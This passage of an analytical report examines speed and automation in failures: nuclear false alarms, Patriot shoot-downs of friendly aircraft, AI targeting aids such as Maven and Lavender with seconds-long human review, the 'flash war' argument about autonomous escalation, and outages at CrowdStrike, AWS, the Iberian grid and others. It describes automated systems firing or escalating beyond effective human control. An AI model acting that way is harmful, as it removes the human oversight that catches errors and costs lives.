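|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | Simulated attack data entered the live system | Satellites and radars saw nothing | 8 minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later over 2,000 | A faulty chip | Sensors saw nothing, and the command posts showed different numbers | A few minutes, though the bomber alert lasted 33 |
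| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | The same chip | The same checks | A few minutes, though the bomber alert lasted 17 |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet system) | Five American launches | Sunlight reflected from clouds | The duty officer doubted it, and no missiles arrived | Under 5 minutes to judge, 23 to be sure |

The 1979 warning was the most convincing because every command post showed the same realistic attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling the president, and the aide rang back to say that there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed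 no launches. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board.

According to the Archive, software simulating an attack for a test somehow fed its output into the live displays. Many accounts instead blame someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests could not reproduce the exact failure.

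The errors of June 1980 were easier to spot. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the posts disagreed with one another and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that each post's display also showed whether the sensors had detected anything. The sensors had detected nothing, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

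The two episodes show the value of independent checks. In 1979 a single error reached four screens, so comparing them would only have made the officers more confident in the false warning. They had to check the satellites and radars, which use separate computers and work on different physical principles. Even this check can fail if both systems happen to give false warnings at the same time. If each independently gave 40 ten-minute false warnings a year, a satellite warning would overlap a radar warning about once in 16 years, though the two would rarely look like the same attack.

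Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the November 1979 alarm would have been much more serious if the radars had picked up unrelated launches at the same time. Such a coincidence was possible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. It also helped that relations with Moscow were fairly calm on the night of the November alarm.

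After 3 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, which let NORAD find it but also sent bomber crews to their aircraft again. Software meant to catch a repeat did not do so in time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, describes the separate test site that NORAD then built. NORAD also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack reports.

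### What a faster chain would have changed

In November 1979 Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to judge that no attack was under way. If software had shown Carter the first warning immediately, his time would have run out before NORAD reached that judgment. He could still have chosen to wait, but everyone around him would have believed that the country might lose its missiles if he did.

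Software that compared each warning with the raw satellite and radar data would have exposed the error within seconds. A faster alarm without a faster check would have brought the country closer to a mistaken launch.

SAC already acted very quickly, but only in ways it could reverse. On 3 June it ordered crews to their bombers and had them start the engines less than two minutes after the first false display. Its policy was to do this even on ambiguous data, because a bomber on the ground cannot escape a warhead and a crew can switch the engines off. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They also described a small failure of coupling, in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post was prepared for take-off under standard procedure once the senior conference began, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

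The Soviet alarm of 1983 had a weaker cross-check. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, so the country had just begun using satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the sun, an American missile field and the satellite happened to line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The satellite's computer reported five launches. Radars could not have detected a real attack for roughly its first 15 minutes, so the lack of a radar detection during that time could not disprove the alarm.

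Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the alert because he thought the United States would never start a war with only five missiles, and because the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", as he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Other operators told him they saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction to army headquarters. The alert had already gone there automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000).

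The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. At least three layers of command stood above his bunker, and the Soviets planned to retaliate only after warheads had exploded on their soil. The worst likely result of reporting the alarm as real was an order to prepare the forces to fire. This willingness to wait was a form of slack that made the country much safer from errors by its own sensors. A faster computer would have sent the same false warning up the chain sooner. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, raises the possibility that the clouds might have produced hundreds of false launches, in which case Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have offered no protection.

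Brown told Carter in 1980 that human safeguards had worked well. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who tested Perrow's theory on the nuclear arsenal, was less reassured and noted that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip rather than the system's design. Both views can be right, since people did catch all of these errors, but the records cover only a handful of cases, mostly in quiet periods.

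### The Patriot shoot-downs

Missile defence leaves much less time, so its designers let computers fire. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode that fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode that fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules but mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed.

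Commanders then tried to add a pause by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who investigated the shoot-downs, describes what happened next. Radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. A battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

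The pause failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the battery was in. His order went to both people and a machine, which interpreted it differently. An approval step works only if the person giving approval knows what it will set off.

Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both suit a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage.

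The Patriots' error rate looks much lower per flight than per engagement. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but the Patriots made only 11 engagements, so 18% of engagements hit a friendly aircraft. In a war with 90 enemy missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. As with the sepsis alerts, a system tested where threats are common will look much worse where they are rare.

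The panel also found that the friend-or-foe signals "performed very poorly", a fault already seen in exercises, and that batteries often lacked data from other radars. Data from other sensors would have helped more than a faster computer.

Earlier tests had also shown the Army that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the crews' training consisted of rote drills and never covered this problem. The Army had tended to put inexperienced people in key positions as well. Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he warned in 1992 about overreliance on the automatic mode, but the Army's own inquiry also criticised the training.

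After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even to defend themselves, and they did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action and did no harm only because no more missiles came. He later concluded that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice fully automated. Training now teaches crews to question the computer, though in 2017 he thought it was still too short.

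### AI targeting aids

Patriot's computer followed fixed rules. Newer aids use machine learning to find objects in images, and language models to sort reports. They usually advise people instead of firing weapons. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to search drone video with software. Maven puts satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. NATO bought a version in 2025.

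A Central Command official told Bloomberg that machine-learning software helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people checked each suggestion. The US military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported that the military's Maven system, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, proposed and ranked targets.

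The claims about saved time come mostly from the people who use these tools.

| Claim | Who makes it | Time per decision this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq | The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University | Not stated |
| A goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour | The same corps | 72 seconds, if 20 people share the work |
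| 80 targets approved an hour with Maven, 30 without | A targeting officer, to Bloomberg in 2024 | 45 seconds, down from two minutes |
| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, in March 2026 | Not stated |
| About 20 seconds to review a person marked as a target | Unnamed Israeli officers, to +972 Magazine in 2024 | 20 seconds |

None of these is a controlled comparison. The 2003 staff may have done work that nobody does any more, as well as the work that software now does. Cooper added that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that does not show how long they take to decide.

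The error figures are older and just as patchy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Image recognition has probably improved since then. At 60% accuracy, a careful reviewer would reject many of the suggestions, and that work would have to fit within the 45 seconds per target.

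The +972 report described Lavender, an Israeli program that rated people in Gaza as likely members of armed groups. Officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 people and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for everyone marked, some 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The officers said they used the 20 seconds they spent on each target mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this account, calling Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that its analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records.

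Whether 20 or 45 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has nothing to check. In the experiment with West Point cadets, people who could check the picture themselves rejected most of the wrong advice.

Even a careful reviewer may be working from old information. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated data that still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. A planner using paper files could have made the same mistake, but at 1,000 targets a day, people have less time to check recent photographs.

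### The flash-war argument

Targeting aids speed up one side's attacks. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, popularised the worry that such systems could cause a "flash war" if both sides had them. The term, which he used in *Army of None* (2018), alludes to the flash crash of 2010. The argument requires all four of its premises to hold.

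Both sides in a conflict have reason to automate their forces, because the slower side expects to lose. This is a strategic complementarity, since each side's automation makes it riskier for the other to leave a person in charge. But commanders also fear weapons they can't control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military took firing authority away from Patriot crews right after the system shot down a second friendly aircraft. However, it faced only nine enemy missiles, and an army under heavy attack might not make the same choice.

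If both sides do automate, their systems could plausibly interact in ways that nobody predicted, because each side hides its software from the other and they can't rehearse together. Patriot's software was "brittle", in Hawley's word, even among allies. In a third incident in 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. But an unpredictable reaction need not be aggressive. A system may also hold its fire when its data are ambiguous, and militaries can program it to do so.

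The argument also requires the exchange to move faster than commanders can respond. This is already true of missile defence but much less true of war as a whole, because ships, aircraft and troops take hours or days to move, and launchers run out of missiles. Share prices, by contrast, can fall 5% in minutes without anything physical moving. The premise is more plausible for cyberattacks and for forces already facing each other at close range.

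Finally, the local fight has to grow into a war before leaders can stop it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by an Army officer, a mathematician and an ethicist, argues that software built to win battles may treat escalation as its best immediate move. The essay compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In two past incidents, leaders had time to decide against escalating. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people, and Iran did not widen the war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump said he cancelled a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due. If a machine had already fired back in 2019, Trump would have been deciding how to answer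 Iran's response.

Reporters raised an early version of the argument in June 1980, when they asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and start a "chain reaction". A defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet leaders complained about the 1979 alarm days later, after newspapers had reported it, but there is no sign that Soviet forces reacted at the time.

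No flash war has happened, and the argument that one could rests on analogy and on incidents that stopped early. The analogy with markets is also incomplete, because an exchange could halt trading for everyone in 2010, while nobody has that authority over two armies. The lack of such an authority makes the danger worse if the four premises hold, but it is not evidence that they do.

### Do the saved minutes go to deliberation?

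Defenders of military AI argue the opposite, that leaders have longer to think if software shortens the work of finding, checking and summarising information. If a missile will land in 30 minutes and staff need 20 to verify the warning and prepare options, leaders have ten minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff work to five minutes, leaders have 25.

This arithmetic is correct when the deadline is set from outside, as with a missile in flight. Early-warning satellites were a test of the same idea. In the United States, they increased warning time from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30. In 1979, officers used the satellites to dismiss a false alarm, as expected if the argument is correct.

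The added warning gave leaders more time, but it also made faster action practical. In the late 1970s, American planners made launching missiles while an attack was still on its way a regular part of war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was real. The Soviet satellites were supposed to double the time leaders had, but within about a year they produced the 1983 false alarm.

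Targeting usually has no fixed deadline, and there the evidence points more clearly towards earlier action. After the officer in the Bloomberg report got faster software, he approved 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once found 50 in a year. Shorter reviews are not always worse, since some of the reviewing time may have become unnecessary. But commanders have little reason to slow down if their superiors judge them by the number of targets.

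Militaries could answer much of this question from their own records by comparing how long people spent on each recommendation, and how often they rejected one, before and after adopting a tool. None has published such figures.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments' firmest promises on human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The US Congress included a similar principle in its defence law for 2025. According to the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement of this kind.

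These are political statements, and no treaty or inspection backs them. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The promises also differ in how much they cover. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a president who decided alone, based on an unchecked AI summary, would satisfy it. The 2022 statement also covers the information that leads to the decision. The false warnings of 1979 to 1983 arose in that information, even though people kept control throughout each of them.

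A human presence does not guarantee human control. Hawley wrote in 2017 that American air-defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met by "having a warm body at the system's control station".

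## Records of failures in shared software and power networks

In shared software and power grids, a defensive action can cause damage by itself if millions of computers or hundreds of power plants carry it out at the same moment. Military planners, by contrast, fear that a defensive action will provoke an enemy.

Parts of a system can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, every part has the same fault and fails on its own. In a cascade, one part's failure causes the next to fail. Preventing the first failure would prevent the others in a cascade, but not in a common-cause failure.

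The size of a common-cause failure is the number of parts that share the fault. The size of a cascade depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until every part has failed.

### The CrowdStrike update

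CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a "sensor" that runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small update that crashed the computers it reached. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a slow and a fast way of updating customers. New versions of the sensor were tested at length, then released to CrowdStrike's own computers and a few early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for went out quickly, because attackers keep changing their methods. The faulty update went out the fast way, so even customers who had stayed two versions behind received it if their version dated from late February or later.

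A program that checks these descriptions before release had a bug and let the faulty one through. CrowdStrike also trusted a stress test from March and four earlier updates of the same type, all successful. The new update made the sensor look up a 21st value when the software supplied only 20. The earlier updates had accepted anything in the 21st position, so no sensor had ever looked there, and the earlier successes hadn't tested the part that failed.

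The CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). That is an average of over 100,000 a minute for the 78 minutes the update was available. It was a clear common-cause failure, since no computer infected another, and machines that were switched off during that time did not crash. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks, because large organisations are CrowdStrike's main customers.

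In some places the common-cause failure then set off a cascade. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the changes.

Recovery was slow because a crashed computer could not download the correction. In many cases someone had to start the machine in a repair mode and delete a file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for a thousand people. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the failure. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was practically complete, but it had taken up to ten days.

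Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update sooner would have spared some computers but not helped those already down. The company later promised to release such updates in stages. AI played no part in the failure, because the descriptions in the update are separate from the sensor's AI models.

### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and many of its own services rely on its database, DynamoDB. On the night of 19 October 2025, the database's internet address in northern Virginia went blank, so other systems could not find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the software that manages the address caused the failure.

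One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of the machines that should handle the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the newest list. They run at separate sites so that the failure of one does no harm. Before applying its list, an Enactor checks that the list is newer than the one in use.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, the Planner issued many newer lists, and another Enactor applied the newest. The slow one had made its check long before, so it overwrote the newest list with its old one. The fast Enactor then ran its routine clean-up of very old lists and deleted the one that had just come into use. This left the address empty and the system in a state that no Enactor could fix, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

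The slow Enactor acted on old data, as in the models of overcorrection. This error could not have happened with only one Enactor. Scott Sagan's warning that backup devices can do more harm than good therefore applies here, although the three copies presumably prevented other outages.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address goes blank. |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address. Systems that depend on the database start to reconnect. |
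| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new requests and restart the machines that manage AWS's physical servers. |
| 5:28 a.m. | The servers can accept new work again, but a backlog of network settings builds up. |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring shows that automatic health checks are failing. |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of machines that fail the checks. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends. |

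The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half. More than four fifths of the disruption came after engineers had repaired the address, as dependent systems tried to recover at the same time.

The first obstacle was a backlog of expired leases. A lease, in AWS's terms, requires a managing system to confirm every few minutes that it is in contact with a physical server. The leases expired gradually during the night, and when the database came back, the managing system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the system had to start again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

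Suppose the managing system can complete 100 renewals a minute, and an attempt expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 servers need renewal and the system works on all of them at once, the job takes 50 minutes, so every attempt expires before it finishes. If it works on 500 at a time, each batch takes five minutes and all 5,000 are done in 50. AWS's engineers recovered from a similar problem by limiting the work. They had no established procedure for this, and they moved carefully to avoid causing further trouble.

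The next obstacle was a safeguard that took machines out of service when they failed a health check and returned them when they passed the next one. New machines came into service before they had received their network settings, so they sometimes failed although nothing was wrong with them. The repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed more checks and led to the removal of still more capacity. Turning the safeguard off brought the healthy machines back.

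Some of the damage reached beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, certain customers of a data-analysis service around the world could not run queries, because the service looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users. It could bypass a system holding account details if that system failed to respond, but the system returned wrong information instead. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and rented machines that were already running kept running.

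### The Iberian blackout

In software, one company usually owns the parts that fail together and can switch off its safeguards. A power grid's safeguards belong to hundreds of plant owners and act in less time than a phone call takes.

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its reconstruction of the events in October 2025. The problem was high voltage, which can destroy equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage passes a set limit.

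Many plants hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any work, and they stop doing this when they disconnect. Power lines also tend to raise the voltage when they carry less power. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at the remaining plants and brought them closer to their own voltage limits.

| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
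| From 12:03 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses about 350 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, taking away about 730 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, taking away about 930 megawatts. |
| 12:33:21 | Automatic protection cuts the main lines to France. |
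| 12:33:24 | The grids of both countries collapse. |

The loss near Badajoz came 19 seconds after the one near Granada, and plants in other provinces followed about one second later. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected. Continental Europe's grid keeps reserves to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so losing the first 2,000 should not have caused a collapse without the rising voltage.

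Two attempts to protect the grid also raised the voltage by reducing the load on its lines. Operators had calmed the earlier swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines. Then, as plants disconnected and the grid ran short of power, automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. In Matsunaga's model, too, a correction that is safe for one of two linked quantities may be unsafe for the other.

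This was protective automation with fixed limits, and AI had no role. No relay had to misread its data to cause the blackout, just as none of the ten funds with price triggers had to make a mistake. The blackout was a cascade, but the plants also had similar limits and faced the same high voltage, which put many of them close to disconnecting at the same time.

The Spanish government's inquiry concluded in June 2025 that some plants had apparently disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it. It also found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. The power companies blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few conventional plants, and Red Eléctrica blamed the plants for not doing their part. Both accusations could be true. When a plant disconnects too early, the remaining plants need more spare capacity to control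 the voltage, so an early disconnection does more harm when spare capacity is low.

Restoring the Spanish transmission grid took until about four the next morning. Engineers have to restart a dead grid piece by piece, matching supply to demand at each step, whereas each plant could disconnect without waiting for the others.

### The race to patch

Software companies now face a similar choice about when to act, because AI tools find flaws faster than people can repair them. *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists call October 2026 "Black October" because researchers disclosed and fixed so many serious flaws, many of them with AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language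 that runs websites around the world. In November the start-up Calif used AI to help uncover a serious flaw in Java, another widely used language.

Late patching gives attackers time to exploit the flaws a patch reveals, but Breeden said in her June 2026 speech that a patch can itself bring down a bank's systems, citing the CrowdStrike update as an example. She concluded that authorities should regard simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

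Both dangers may be growing. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models and AI agents to reverse-engineer patches. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at writing patches.

An invented example shows how faster attackers change the best time to install a patch. Suppose a break-in would cost a bank 100 units, a faulty patch would cost it 50, and 2% of patches are faulty. Installing immediately then has an expected cost of 1 unit. Each day the bank waits, other users have an even chance of discovering a fault that is still hidden, and attackers have a fixed chance of breaking in.

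| Days the bank waits | Expected cost if attackers succeed 0.2% of the time each day | Expected cost if they succeed 1% of the time each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.13 |

The bank should wait two days to install the patch if attackers are slow, but install it immediately if they are five times as likely to succeed. Every other bank faces the same calculation, so they all install it at once. This creates a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, in which a faulty patch brings down every bank on the same day. Each bank's expected loss is still 1 unit, but customers would have no working bank.

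Waiting also helps only if somebody else installs the update first. If every bank waits two days, nobody discovers the fault, and all of them have been exposed to attackers for nothing. Institutions used to update at different speeds, so the faster ones tested updates for the rest by accident, much as staggered review dates spread out the sales in Kohli's simulated market.

Breeden's speech gives quick recovery as much weight as preventing failure. Recovery matters whether an attacker or a patch caused the disruption, and the CrowdStrike and AWS outages both lasted far longer than the faults that started them.

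### Seven outages in a week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026 a run of outages seemed to confirm the fear of simultaneous disruption.

| Date | What failed | Cause given by the organisation or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix, exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | Communications for US air traffic control | A new router that was incompatible with other equipment |
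| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines' departures | A technical fault, not a cyberattack |
| 17 November | Apple's music and app stores | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical fault |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to PHP patches |

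News reports date the start of the Microsoft outage to 11 November, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives 12 November. Many customers had no email for almost 24 hours. A defect caused certain servers to freeze under load. Three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams chat traffic onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled all three at once.

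Greenbaum (2026), in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*, reports that when some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, and failures then spread across groups of servers. Suppose ten groups each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and the others share its traffic, their load rises to 89%, and if two fail, it rises to 100%, which the remaining groups can just carry. But if a defect freezes any group that goes above 85%, the first failure brings down all the rest. Because all the groups had the same defect, a sensible way of sharing work led to a cascade.

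The air traffic failure began when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) switched on a new router in Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris said that an incompatibility between two types of router caused a "flooding" of messages. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that the flood at times disrupted both the main and backup lines at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, which offered the same kind of reassurance as CrowdStrike's four earlier updates.

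Officials then grounded every departing flight in the country for more than four hours rather than keep flying with unreliable radar and radio. This was also a protective action applied everywhere at once, though a deliberate one, and it left aircraft and crews in the wrong places. The Washington Post counted more than 18,000 cancelled flights between Friday and Sunday.

The NSA outage has the closest connection to AI. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency said only that its network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. The statements are compatible, since patching is a form of maintenance.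 Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that a source confirmed Clayton's explanation, but that nobody has established whether AI found the flaw behind that patch. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

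The claim that AI contributed to the NSA outage holds only if AI helped find flaws in PHP, those flaws led to urgent patching, and the patching took the network down. A senior official and anonymous sources support the last step, but the agency has not published an account.

The other six outages have no such chain. Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its failure, and it had begun installing the defective fix in the summer, before the October rush. The FAA was replacing old equipment. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government had "zero evidence" that the events were connected, and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, agreed. But Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, quoted an unnamed expert who suspected AI, without offering evidence.

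The stated explanations for the events don't fit a cascade, in which one outage causes the next, or a common cause, such as the same faulty patch. A weaker link is still possible. Senator Mark Warner said that flaws found by AI had put "enormous pressure" on companies and governments to make fixes. If that pressure makes organisations change their software more often, outages will become more frequent everywhere, even if they have no other connection.

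Seven outages in seven days may also be a coincidence. If a hundred large American organisations each have two noticeable outages a year, there are nearly four a week on average, and seven or more would occur by chance in about one week in ten. If there were only 50 outages a year in total, such a week would occur about once in 300 years. Nobody seems to have published the real rate. Press coverage also distorts the count, because a sign-in problem at a hotel chain would probably not make national news in a week with fewer outages.

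Investigators could test Warner's explanation by checking whether outages are more common in the days after an urgent patch than at other times. They would need to know when each organisation installed its patches, which most organisations do not disclose.

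## Measures that damp reactions and how well they work

Exchanges, grid operators and software companies damp sudden reactions in several ways, most of which they adopted after a failure. Some stop everyone for a while. Others spread the same actions over more time, require a second opinion before anyone acts, or coordinate what two actors do. Most have drawbacks on ordinary days.

### Stopping the market

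American exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Under today's rules, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. During a halt, traders can check the news and raise cash, and the exchanges collect waiting orders into an auction that restarts trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy explains that circuit breakers were meant to keep prices from overshooting, not to change their direction.

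In the feedback model of overcorrection, a halt helps because everyone gets more current data while nobody acts. It doesn't bring in buyers or relieve anyone who must sell to repay a loan.

The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), in which the exchanges reviewed the halts with advisers from trading firms, concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became about as steady as on other days that spring. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, reaching lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close.

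The halts did not reach every market at once. Staff at the CME, where index futures trade, learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute after shares had stopped. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. The CME has since agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to start from.

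### Racing to beat a halt

Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it, which brings the halt closer and gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it is another strategic complementarity.

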